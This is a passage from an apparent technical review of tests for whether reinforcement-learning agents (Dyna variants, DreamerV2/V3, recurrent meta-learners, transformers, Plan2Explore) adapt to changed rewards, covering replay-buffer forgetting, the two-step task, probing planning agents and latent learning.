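Recomputing values helps only if the model can predict what happens off the agent's usual route, and He and colleagues found that it often can't. They trained 30 agents on each of two standard control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Starting from states the agents normally visited, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the true ones for every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole). In all three tasks, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. MuZero's model predicts one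 step at a time, so its design doesn't tie it to a policy, but it still depends on the old policy because that policy supplied its training data.

He and colleagues then replaced the policy network's suggestions with equal weights for all actions, and the value network with random continuations, so that the search had to rely on the model. In Cart Pole, the search did much worse with the learned model than with the true rules of the task. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. They conclude that the policy network both saves time and keeps the search among actions whose results the model predicts well.

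After a reward changes, this protection becomes an obstacle, because the best action may now be one the policy network rarely proposes. More noise would make the search try that action but also lead it into sequences the model predicts badly. That could explain why moderate noise worked best on Mountain Car, though He and colleagues changed no rewards and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

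### Old rewards and forgotten ones

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn to predict hidden states and rewards from camera images. PlaNet searches over action sequences each time it acts, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on experience simulated by its model. Van Seijen and colleagues could not assess PlaNet on Mountain Car because it never learned the original task. They suggest that the distance to a terminal state was the problem, since reaching one takes 80 to 120 steps in Mountain Car, compared with 10 to 15 in a task PlaNet was known to solve.

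Wan and colleagues therefore used that task, Reacher, in which the agent moves a two-jointed arm to rest its tip on a target. They put two targets in opposite corners to serve as T1 and T2, and the agent earned the target's reward at every step it spent there. Both agents learned the original task, but neither adapted after relearning, whether the experimenters kept the replay buffer or cleared and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement.

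To see why, they mapped the reward that each agent's model predicted for every position of the arm's tip. With the old buffer, the model overestimated the reward at T1. With the cleared buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but was badly wrong everywhere else. The new data all came from the T1 region, and the network lost what it had learned about the rest, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In both cases the agents were planning with inaccurate reward predictions, so better planning would not have helped.

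When Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues repeated the test, DreamerV2 with a large buffer overestimated the reward at T1, predicting about 2.5 instead of 1. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of its training data, so it would predict 2.5 if half of its samples of T1 were old. Whenever more than a third of those samples are old, the average exceeds T2's reward of 2, so going to T1 remains the best choice under the agent's model.

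When Wan and colleagues did not clear the buffer, neither agent reached 80 per cent of the best return at any setting, even after training everywhere on the new task. Training DreamerV2 for longer did not help. Both agents could learn the new task with a cleared buffer, so the old data held them back rather than the difficulty of the task.

Wan and colleagues also built an agent for Mountain Car that avoids the dilemma by not using a neural network. Adaptive linear Dyna describes each state with a few active features from a large set, so what it learns at T1 barely affects its predictions elsewhere. It updates its model from each new step and plans from a stored list of visited states, without keeping old rewards. The agent came close to the best return after relearning, even when random actions replaced half of its own.

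It needed a long list, however. With a short one, states near T1 soon replaced all the others, and the planner stopped updating values elsewhere. An earlier version, which planned from artificial feature patterns instead of states it had visited, did not adapt at all.

When Wan and colleagues used neural networks for the model and the values, they had to bring back replayed rewards to prevent forgetting. None of the buffer sizes and sampling methods they tried let this agent adapt. With longer relearning, its model forgot T2's reward altogether.

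### Forgetting only nearby experience

An ordinary replay buffer discards its oldest records first, whatever they describe. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only this rule. When a new step arrives, their buffer checks for stored steps from nearby states and, if it already holds enough of them, discards the oldest of that group. If the limit were 100 steps per neighbourhood, about 100 new visits to T1 would clear out the old rewards there and leave every record of T2 in place, without the agent having to detect that anything had changed.

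The buffer needs a measure of what counts as nearby, and in a camera image two similar pictures may show places that are far apart. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues trained a network $f$ to turn each state into a list of numbers, placing states one action apart close together and pushing other states away from each other. Two states are neighbours if

$$\lVert f(s_i) - f(s_j) \rVert < D$$

for some chosen distance $D$. The network learned from random movement at the start of training and then stayed fixed.

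With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car while storing about 30,000 steps. The best ordinary buffer stored 4.5 million steps, and the agent still failed to adapt. In a small grid seen from above as an image, the agent adapted with about 25,600 steps in the new buffer, or 100 for each of the 256 states.

In the same grid, two agents with large ordinary buffers also came close to the best return for a time and then got worse. At some point during relearning, new visits to T1 outnumbered the old ones while the buffer still held records of T2. Later those records disappeared too. A tester who measured these agents only once, while their return was near its best, would have judged them adaptive.

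PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues could not simply delete single steps. They blanked out the old reward instead and kept the images and actions around it, so the agents could keep learning from the old data how the arm moves. Both agents came close to the best return on Reacher after relearning, and DreamerV2 also did so in a version where the targets moved to new positions every episode. With the old reward blanked out, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a small ordinary buffer, it also predicted about 1 there but forgot the reward at T2.

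The fault in the original agents lay in the choice of memories they trained on, since the experimenters fixed it by changing that choice and little else in the design. On a task this short, PlaNet's search and DreamerV2's imagined training can evidently carry a new reward to distant states, provided the model is accurate.

The method's distance measure will be poor unless random movement visits most of the relevant states early on. The method also needs a fixed layout, since a blocked passage would change which states are close to each other. The Reacher targets were only about 25 actions away on average, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks might also require better planning. The buffer has to compare every new step with all the stored ones, which takes more computation as the buffer grows.

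### Separate predictors for separate regions

Alver and colleagues divided up the model instead. Their agent groups states by the rewards it finds there during early exploration and learns a partial model for each group. In the LoCA tasks it consistently grouped the states into T1, T2 and everywhere else. The simplest version has a complete network and buffer for each group and used about three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. Another version shares one network but gives each group its own reward head, the part of the network that outputs the predicted reward. This version used about as much memory and computing time as the ordinary agent.

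A classifier detects rewards that don't match what the agent has seen before. When it detects the first reward of 1 at T1, the agent discards its old records for that group, freezes the rest of the network and retrains only the reward head for T1. This keeps the prediction for T2 from changing. The agent also samples equally from every group when it updates its values, so the many new steps near T1 don't dominate the updates.

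Partial models adapted much faster than local forgetting in every comparison (Mountain Car, the image grid and both versions of Reacher). They also did so when Alver and colleagues added noise to the rewards and made the area around T1 slippery.

This speed comes from assumptions that suit LoCA particularly well. LoCA's rewards take three distinct values in three separate places, and the change is sudden and large. In a task that rewards an agent for how fast it runs, reward varies smoothly and may not form natural groups. A reward that shrank slightly on each visit might never look unusual enough to trigger the classifier. Local forgetting needs neither reward groups nor a change detector, so it should cope better in both cases, but neither research team has tested them.

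### DreamerV3 and later world models

The most recent LoCA results found for this report are from Alver and colleagues' 2024 experiments, and none of the results found test DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2, two newer world-model agents. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten desirable properties for agents that keep learning, including a world model that the agent continually revises. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten.

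Recent experiments show that old data still causes problems for DreamerV3. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, then weakened or disabled the figure's motors. One group of agents kept training on its full history, another used only its latest 10,000 steps, and a third used a buffer that preserves a varied sample of past experience. The table gives the average return over the 90,000 frames after the change, for five seeds.

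| Change | Full history | Latest 10,000 steps | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors weakened for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors weakened and restored in turn | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old experience helped when the change was permanent and hurt when the old conditions returned or nothing had changed. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple estimation problem. An agent wants to know a quantity that has shifted by $M$, and it has $n_o$ old measurements and $n_f$ fresh ones, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The best weight to give the old measurements is

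$$\beta^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n_f}{M^2 + \sigma^2/n_o + \sigma^2/n_f}$$

With 90 old measurements, 10 new ones and a variance of 1, the best weight for the old data is about 1 per cent after a shift of 3 (the size of the drop at T1) and about 83 per cent after a shift of 0.1. An agent that samples its buffer at random gives the old data a weight of 90 per cent in both cases.

In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) had DreamerV3 detect the change itself from a sudden rise in its prediction error. After gravity doubled, an agent that discarded its old experience averaged 459 in the later part of retraining, compared with 256 for one that kept it. After a milder change in gravity, the agent that kept its old experience recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded it levelled off at about 716. Each average comes from only three runs, all starting from the same trained agent.

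Neither method would be enough for LoCA. These agents could train throughout the changed world, so their latest steps covered everything they needed. In a LoCA relearning phase, a buffer limited to the latest steps would soon contain nothing about T2. Yang's detector also monitors predictions of how the hidden state will change, not of reward, so a drop in T1's reward probably wouldn't trigger it.

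Most other recent tests also change how the world works and let the agent retrain. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), DreamerV2 recovered sooner than PPO, a standard model-free agent, after a key-and-door puzzle was changed. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), the agent took about 10,000 steps to adjust to a change in how a real model car handled, and about 40,000 to move from a simulated car to the real one. That study leaves reward changes to future work. *Library of Hands* (2026) covers a newer family of world models, including LeWM, but it also changes what the agent's actions do.

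*Mars* (2024) tested a DreamerV3 agent, trained in the survival game Crafter, in altered versions of the game. Its average reward fell from 11.5 to 5.3 when only the terrain changed, and to 1.2 when the terrain, survival rules and task requirements all changed. The agent had no relearning phase, so these scores show that its knowledge transferred poorly, but not whether it could adjust the rest of its behaviour after learning about a change.

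*Adaptive World Models* (2024) did change the reward. Simulated runners earned reward for matching a target speed, and the target changed from one episode to the next. An unmodified Dreamer agent struggled, but versions that conditioned their behaviour on an estimate of the current task adapted. This was an easier problem than LoCA's because the new target applied wherever the runner went. In LoCA, the agent encounters the new reward in one place and has to act on it in another.

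## Testing meta-learned and recurrent agents

Many of the failures in the last section came from retraining a network on old or one-sided data. A meta-learned agent can avoid this problem because its weights stay fixed after training and it learns about a change through its memory. Whether it adapts immediately depends on how it learned to use that memory during training.

### Learning with fixed weights

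*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) trained recurrent networks on sets of related tasks with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The networks' internal activity came to carry out a second learning procedure, which could differ from the one that had trained them. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) developed this into a theory of how the prefrontal cortex learns. At each step, the paper's network received the current observation, its previous action and the reward that followed, and produced action probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

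A recurrent network carries its activity over from one step to the next. In the type they used, called long short-term memory (LSTM), each unit stores a number $c$ and updates it at every step:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is new information from the inputs, $f_t$ sets how much of the old number the unit keeps, and $i_t$ sets how much of the new information it adds.

Suppose one of two halls usually has a prize, and the halls occasionally swap roles. One unit in a recurrent network stores a number. On each trip, it keeps 90 per cent of that number, then adds 1 after evidence for hall A (a prize there, or no prize in hall B) or subtracts 1 after evidence for hall B. Two prizes in hall A raise the number from 0 to 1.9. Two trips to hall A without a prize then lower it to 0.71 and $-0.36$. A network that chooses hall A when the number is positive and hall B when it is negative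 would now switch to hall B, with no change in its weights.

The network learns to keep such a tally without being programmed to. The agent earns more reward when the network's weights make its memory track something useful, so a model-free training rule reinforces those weights over thousands of episodes.

In the simplest demonstration, the network chose between two levers whose reward probabilities changed between episodes. With its weights frozen, it tried both levers in each new episode and settled on the better one about as efficiently as standard algorithms. Networks trained on pairs of levers whose probabilities always added up to 1 found the better lever faster, because a failure on one lever was also evidence for the other.

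### The two-step task

The best-known evidence that such a network uses a model comes from the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 to separate model-free from model-based choice. In one version, every trip starts in a lobby with two doors. The left door usually leads to hall A but occasionally to hall B, and the right door does the opposite. The usual route is called a common transition and the other a rare one. Each hall has a prize with some probability, which changes over time.

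*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the original design, in which 70 per cent of transitions are common. Each hall offers a further choice, and the reward probabilities drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

Rare transitions distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose both halls have an estimated value of 0.5, 80 per cent of transitions are common and the learning rate is 0.5. The agent turns left, makes a rare transition to hall B and finds a prize. A model-free learner raises the value of turning left to 0.75, leaves turning right at 0.5 and goes left again. A planner raises the value of hall B to 0.75. Turning left is then worth $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.55$ and turning right is worth 0.70, so the planner goes right.

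Researchers measure how often the agent repeats its last choice, which they call the stay probability. For a model-free learner, a prize raises this probability by the same amount after either kind of transition. For a planner, a prize raises it after a common transition and lowers it after a rare one. The usual sign of model-based choice is therefore an interaction between reward and transition:

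$$I = \left[P(\text{stay} \mid \text{common, prize}) - P(\text{stay} \mid \text{common, none})\right] - \left[P(\text{stay} \mid \text{rare, prize}) - P(\text{stay} \mid \text{rare, none})\right]$$

A model-free learner that stays 80 per cent of the time after a reward and 30 per cent otherwise, after both common and rare transitions, has an interaction of 0. A planner that has the same figures after common transitions but reverses them after rare ones has an interaction of $0.5 - (-0.5) = 1$.

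Wang and colleagues trained eight networks, each with 48 LSTM units, on a version of the task in which 80 per cent of transitions were common and there was no choice to make in the halls. One hall gave a reward with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and these probabilities had a 2.5 per cent chance of swapping before each trip. After 10,000 episodes of 100 trips, they froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 new episodes. The networks' choices showed the model-based pattern. In the one network they analysed in detail, the reward prediction errors also closely matched a planner's ($r^2 = 0.89$) and were unrelated to the part of a model-free learner's errors that the planner's did not share.

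A prize after a rare transition works like a small revaluation test, because the agent learns about hall B's reward by going through the left door and has to use that knowledge when deciding whether to take the right door. But a rat usually takes a devaluation test only once, whereas each of these networks made a million training trips, about 200,000 of them with rare transitions, and earned reward for responding correctly. None of the paper's six main simulations is a devaluation test in which the agent learns an outcome's new value separately from the choice that leads to it.

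### Model-free strategies that look like planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that agents can produce the interaction without planning. They studied a simplified task much like the one the networks later learned, with 80 per cent common transitions and halls whose reward probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, swapped every 50 trips. The simplification gave planning an advantage. In the original task, a planner earned rewards on 55.7 per cent of trips and a simple model-free learner on 55.8 per cent. In the simplified task, the planner earned rewards on 64.9 per cent and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

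It also created a statistical problem. The simple model-free learner ignored the transitions, yet its stay probabilities showed a clear interaction. The chance of either a common transition with a prize or a rare one without a prize is $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$ after the agent picks the better door, but only 0.20 after it picks the worse one. These two kinds of trip therefore mostly follow good choices. The agent tends to make good choices when it already strongly prefers the better door, so it is likely to repeat them whatever happens on the trip.

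Akam and colleagues confirmed that testers can correct for this by adding a term to the statistical analysis that indicates whether the previous choice was the better one. Adding the term removed the model-free learner's false interaction but not the planner's interaction.

The correction does not address their second objection, which concerns how the agent's state is defined. Their "reward-as-cue" agent includes the outcome of the last trip in its current state. The lobby therefore counts as four states, depending on which hall the agent was last in and whether it found a prize there. The agent learns a value for each door in each state by ordinary model-free updates, for a total of only eight values. The table compares its choices with those of the other two learners after a trip through the left door.

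| Last trip through the left door | Simple model-free learner | Planner | Reward-as-cue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall A, prize | Left | Left | Left |
| Hall A, no prize | Right | Right | Right |
| Hall B (rare), prize | Left | Right | Right |
| Hall B (rare), no prize | Right | Left | Left |

The table shows which way the last trip pushes each learner. The reward-as-cue agent has learned four fixed responses, such as "after a prize in hall B, go right". It doesn't predict where the right door leads, and it needs no further learning when the halls swap.

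Only the last trip affects this agent's choice, while a planner's choices reflect several earlier trips, so looking further back can tell them apart. But Akam and colleagues also describe a "latent-state" agent that uses more of its history. It assumes that one hall is currently the good one and tracks the probability that it is hall A. The probability starts at 0.5, and a prize in hall A raises it to 0.8. The agent then allows for a 2 per cent chance that the halls have swapped, which lowers the probability to 0.788, and a second prize in hall A raises it to 0.94. The agent usually turns left when hall A is probably good and right when hall B is, without working out where the doors lead.

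With the best settings, this agent earned about as much as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trips in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two only by fitting both models to the choices and comparing the fits. They used ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trips, and they warn that distinguishing the agents will be harder with smaller sets of real data.

The objection applies directly to recurrent networks, whose inputs include everything these strategies need. The LSTM that keeps a tally in the example above is a rough latent-state agent. Wang and colleagues found that their networks' choices depended on several earlier trips, which rules out the pure reward-as-cue strategy but not the latent-state one. Their comparison of prediction errors doesn't rule out the latent-state strategy either. The planner they used as a reference also kept track of which hall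 was currently good, so a latent-state network would probably make similar errors.

### Which strategy the networks learn

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on a two-stage task and fitted four families of model to the networks' choices. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model predicted choice probabilities consistent with the networks' from trial to trial. The networks' activity fell into groups according to the last hall and whether it had given a reward. Within each group, the activity lay along a curve, and its position on the curve roughly corresponded to the probability of each action.

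More training moved the networks closer to the latent-state solution. This makes sense if the transitions never change, because working out where the doors lead each time then has no benefit. The result comes from a conference poster, so it needs a fuller replication, but it is better evidence about the networks' strategy than the interaction alone.

The most useful behavioural control is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that the left door usually leads to hall B. Suppose hall A gives a prize with a probability of 0.8 and hall B with 0.2, and the agent knows this. Turning left wins a prize on 68 per cent of trips while the left door usually leads to hall A, but on only 32 per cent after a reversal. An agent with a fixed rule linking hall A to the left door keeps turning left, while a planner that updates its estimates of the transitions learns to turn right. *The Anterior Cingulate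 Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used such reversals for this reason.

Reversals make a fixed rule harder, but not impossible, to learn. A network that encounters reversals throughout training could learn to recognise four situations, one for each combination of good hall and door layout, and store the right door for each. Akam and colleagues acknowledge this solution but point out that it is much more complex.

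The reversals should also happen without warning. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* simulated a version in which a cue signaled each reversal. A cue probably makes the fixed rule easier to learn, since the agent needs only one set of responses for each cue.

### Transformers that adapt in context

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can also adapt with fixed weights. It takes a long record of past steps as input, rather than compressing its history into a running memory, and can use any of those steps when choosing an action. It might imitate value learning by keeping running estimates of the reward from each action, look up an earlier episode that went well and repeat it, or plan by linking separate steps together.

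The lobby test would distinguish planning from the other two. After the agent finds that the prize beyond hall A is now worthless, its record still contains many trips in which turning left from the lobby earned 10 points. An agent that repeats its best past trip goes left, and so does one that has updated its estimates only for the steps it has just taken. An agent turns right only if it combines an old step from the lobby to hall A with a recent step from hall A to the worthless prize.

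Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, trained a transformer on navigation tasks modelled on rodent experiments and found that its strategy matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning. The transformer stored intermediate results alongside its memories of past steps and used them to choose actions. If those results depend on the old reward, they could become outdated when the reward changes. A tester could check this by changing the reward early in the record of past steps for some agents and late for others.

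Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found evidence of value learning in Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3 70B. As the model solved simple reinforcement-learning problems from the record in its prompt, parts of its internal activity closely followed the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning. Interventions on that activity showed that it contributed to the model's estimates of value. The model had learned only to predict text and was not trained specifically to imitate a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Neither study ran the standard revaluation tests, and two very different networks are too few to establish what transformers do in general.

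### Evidence from inside the network

Since several strategies can produce the same choices, researchers also look at what a network's memory contains. They often train a probe, a simple model that predicts some fact, such as the agent's next move, from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the agent uses it. To find that out, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

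In another of Wang and colleagues' simulations, reward probabilities were stable in some periods and changed often in others. The network learned faster from each outcome in the changeable periods, and about 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable the task currently was. When the experimenters suppressed the two units that tracked this most closely, the network learned more slowly from new outcomes. Its weights stayed the same, so those units were helping to control how quickly the network learned within an episode.

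The most direct evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent called DRC in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. DRC learns by a model-free rule and has no built-in world model. The researchers used probes on its memory to predict, for each square, which way the agent would later step onto it and which way it would push a box off it. Together these predictions formed a planned route, which the agent refined when given extra time to compute before moving.

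Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's memory at particular squares to represent a different route, which the agent tended to follow. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues also steered such an agent's later actions by editing its memory along the directions their probes had found. They noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles before a difficult stretch, which gave it more steps in which to compute.

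This is strong evidence that a model-free training rule can produce an agent that forms a route and acts on it. It is weaker evidence about revaluation, because solving a puzzle is worth the same in every level. The experimenters changed the route in the agent's memory but not the value of an outcome. An agent could be very good at planning routes to targets and still be unable to account for one target becoming worthless.

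In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a more open-ended task. Their recurrent agent had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in an area of 96 by 96 squares, but it could see only 9 by 11 squares at a time. It earned reward for keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half their maximum. In new areas, with its weights frozen, it first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where it had found food. Among those places, it preferred ones where it had eaten less often.

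The researchers trained probes to predict the agent's past or future position from its current activity, to measure how far ahead its memory reached. They fitted each probe on the first three-quarters of an episode and tested it on the rest. A probe that predicts a future position may be detecting a plan or a regular habit of movement.

Some versions of the agent were also trained to output their position relative to the start, which makes their memory more likely to store location. Finding location in their memory is therefore less surprising than finding it in the memory of an agent trained only on reward.

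Simmons-Edler and colleagues changed the agent's design and training rather than its memory during an episode. Replacing the recurrent part with a network that has no memory significantly reduced performance, which shows that the agents needed memory. Removing the training on position reduced performance in large areas but not in small ones. These results don't show that the agents compared possible futures, because an agent could find food by remembering where it was and walking back there. A devaluation test could help settle this, for instance by feeding the agent until it is full and checking whether it stops returning to food it remembers.

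### Holding out a kind of change

A meta-learned agent learns quickly because its training has already covered what can change. Jensen describes it as learning quickly when a new task comes from the same distribution as its training tasks. A tester therefore has to know what that distribution contained, and holding back a few values from training is not enough.

Wang and colleagues held back particular values in two of their simulations. In one, the network handled reward probabilities from ranges it had not trained on, but those ranges lay between ones it had trained on. In the other, it had to find out which of two pictures was rewarded, and it chose correctly from the second trial on, even when it had never seen the pictures before. Only 14 of 50 networks learned this task fully, so the result also depends on which networks the tester examines. In both simulations, the rules were the same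 as in training.

Another of their simulations comes close to immediate adaptation. Only one of two cues led to a reward, and the cues sometimes swapped roles. After the network encountered the change in one cue, its value for the other changed too, before it had any new experience with that other cue. Because the two cues had opposite values throughout training, the network could have learned this link as a fixed rule rather than reasoning from indirect evidence, as it appears to do. Testing it with cues whose values change independently would show whether it always applies the rule.

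A tester can instead make the held-out change progressively less like anything in training:

| Changes in the training tasks | Change in the test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Halls pay 0.9 and 0.1 and swap | Halls pay 0.7 and 0.3 and swap | The agent's response extends to new reward values |
| Rewards change in some buildings | Rewards change in a new building | The response extends to new places |
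| Only rewards change | The doors lead to different halls | The agent can adapt to a kind of change it has not met |
| Rewards and transitions change, but the best later choice stays the same | A previously rejected later choice becomes the best | The agent can combine what it knows in a way that training never required |

The relearning phase places the agent directly in hall A. If every training trip started in the lobby, this placement is itself new, and the agent might fail because its memory was never trained on such starts. The training tasks should therefore include such placements, along with the kinds of change that the tester has not reserved for the test.

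A failure on a held-out kind of change is also hard to interpret on its own. A network trained only with fixed doors did not need to keep track of where they led, and ignoring this may have been the best use of its memory. The tester should train a second group of networks with the same design on changing doors. If that group passes in new buildings and the first group fails, the design can support this kind of adaptation, and the first group failed because its training did not require it.

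## Testing latent learning: exploration first, reward later

Most of the tests described so far start with an agent that has already learned to earn a reward. In a latent learning test, the agent first explores an environment without reward. The tester then introduces a reward or names a goal and scores the agent's first attempt to reach it.

An ordinary Q-learner can't pass a latent learning test. If every reward is 0 and every value starts at 0, each update compares 0 with $0 + \gamma \times 0$, so the values stay at 0 however long the agent explores. A successor-based agent can pass, at least in a simple maze, because it fills in its table of expected visits as it explores, even without reward. A model-based agent can pass because it learns where each action leads during exploration.

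The tester has to report how the agent finds out about the reward. Blodgett's rats had to find the food themselves, so their first informed run was the next one. Testers usually give an artificial agent the reward function or a goal as input, so its first attempt is already informative. Some agents retrain a policy offline before they act, so the tester should also report how much computation the agent does between receiving this input and making that attempt.

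### Comparison groups

A good first attempt does not by itself show latent learning, because the agent may have found the goal by searching, or exploration may have taught it general skills, such as how to get through doors. The table gives invented results for four groups of agents in the same maze.

| Group | Success on the first attempt | What the score includes |
|---|---|---|
| Never explored | 20% | Luck and searching |
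| Explored other mazes | 35% | The above, plus general skill in mazes |
| Explored this maze | 60% | The above, plus knowledge of this maze |
| Trained with the reward in this maze | 90% | Practice at the task itself |

Exploring this maze raised success by 40 percentage points, but only 25 of those came from knowing its layout. The tester should also compare the length of each route with the shortest one, since an agent can wander a lot and still succeed if the time limit is generous.

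In one version of the test, the agent gets no reward while it explores. In the other, it earns rewards for reaching some goals and passes other objects that only later become goals. The second version is convenient for deep agents because they can learn to follow goal instructions before the test, but the rewarded goals can influence what they learn about everything else.

### Objects passed on the way to other goals

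*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) used the second version. Each maze contained 20 objects, and a cue told the agent which one to reach. Fifteen served as goals during training. The agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them. The held-out objects differed from maze to maze.

The agents could see only the 5 by 5 squares around them, so they usually had to know where an object was to go straight to it. As a check, the experimenters also sent them to the 15 trained objects from new starting points. They ran the experiment with two kinds of agent:

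| | Reinforcement learning from pixels | Imitation from text grids |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learned from | Rewards for reaching goals | Examples of optimal routes |
| Mazes | 3,072, with 7 by 7 rooms; some came up far more often than others | 100, with 5 by 5 rooms; all equally often |
| Goals per episode | Five in a row in the same maze | One |
| Past episodes supplied in the retrieval condition | Relevant and irrelevant ones | Relevant ones only |

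Without retrieval, both kinds of agent did much worse on the held-out objects than on the trained ones. They still reached some held-out objects, because an agent can find an object by searching the maze.

In the retrieval condition, the experimenters added past episodes to the agent's context, including at least one with information about the goal's location. Both kinds of agent then reached the held-out objects significantly more often, but still much less often than the trained objects.

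### Why knowledge in the weights can go unused

Both kinds of agent also trained to reproduce what they observed, so their networks had to process every object they passed, including the held-out ones.

But the network can learn to reproduce a red sphere while it is in view without learning how to reach it from across the maze. Suppose the cue is "blue pyramid" and the agent passes the red sphere on the way. Training adjusts the network's actions for the blue pyramid at each square along the route. No training step in this maze requires the right action for the cue "red sphere", so training gives the network no pressure to store the route to the sphere in a form that cue could later retrieve. A planner with a one-step model avoids this problem because it stores where actions lead separately from the goal.

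In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues showed the gap more clearly by training a transformer on 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 input symbols into output symbols. In some codebooks, certain symbol pairs appeared in the definition but never in an encoding exercise. The trained model had stored these pairs in its weights and could recite them. It could also use them to encode messages when the definition was in its context, but it almost always failed when the definition was absent.

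A maze agent that fails on a held-out object may have information about the object's location that it can't use. A failure on the first attempt therefore doesn't show that the agent lacked this information.

A model can sometimes answer from its weights alone when the answer follows from a familiar pattern. In a test on facts about categories, the model without retrieval did fairly well on held-out questions when similar things shared similar properties, but worse after the experimenters reduced these cues. A maze tester should therefore place objects at random. Otherwise, an agent that has learned that spheres are usually near pyramids could find a sphere without having learned where it was in this maze.

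### What retrieval shows

The retrieval results show that past episodes contained useful information about the held-out objects and that the agents could use it once it was in their context. The extra input alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit, since irrelevant examples did not help in a test on reversed facts, such as answering "Who taught Aristotle?" after learning whom Plato taught.

The experimenters chose the episodes, so the results don't show that an agent could find the right one by itself. The imitation agents had even more help, because their episodes came from the same maze and included the goal object. The experimenters found that these episodes also had to start at or near the agent's current position. An agent could therefore follow an old route until the object came into view, without combining parts of different routes. Supplying two episodes that each cover half the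 way would test whether an agent can combine them.

Retrieval helped only agents whose training had prepared them to use it. Reinforcement-learning agents that trained with one goal per episode instead of five failed on the held-out objects even with retrieval. An agent that pursues five goals in the same maze earns more reward if it remembers what it passed on the way to earlier goals, so it can learn to use its context. Training on 100 mazes instead of 3,072 also greatly reduced performance on held-out objects.

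The agent can instead do the extra work during training, for example by practising routes to objects it has only passed. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the agent then doesn't have to find the right memory later, but someone has to guess which objects will matter.

### Exploring with a world model

Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced, is close to the first version of the test. The agent explores without any task reward and learns a world model from camera images. To decide where to go, it trains five small networks to predict the next image in compressed form and seeks out situations in which their predictions disagree. Its exploration reward is the variance of the $K=5$ predictions $\mu_k$ around their mean $\bar{\mu}$:

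$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar{\mu}(s,a)\right)^2$$

If each prediction were a single number and the networks predicted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the reward would be 2.5. If they predicted 1.9, 2, 2, 2 and 2.1, it would be 0.005. Disagreement is more useful here than prediction error, which stays high for anything random, such as static on a screen. With enough data, all five networks predict the average of the static, so their disagreement disappears.

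After exploration, the tester supplies a reward function. The agent uses it to label its stored experience, learns to predict the reward, and trains a new policy inside the world model before attempting the task for the first time. The table gives scores for some of the 20 simulated control tasks, after 3.5 million steps of experience.

| Task | Random exploration | Plan2Explore | Dreamer, trained with the task reward |
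|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 1 | 784 | 889 |
| Hopper Hop | 12 | 433 | 337 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 464 | 271 | 436 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 342 | 564 | 695 |

On average, Plan2Explore achieved about 81 per cent of the score of Dreamer, an agent that received the task reward throughout. Random exploration did better than Plan2Explore on four of the 20 tasks, and the experimenters ran each task with only three random seeds. The results show that a world model can make unrewarded experience useful, but that the benefit depends on what the agent did while exploring.

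The agent also got more information than a rat that finds food in one place, because the reward function applied to everything in the agent's memory. The test would be closer to Blodgett's if the tester revealed the reward only at the places the agent visits.

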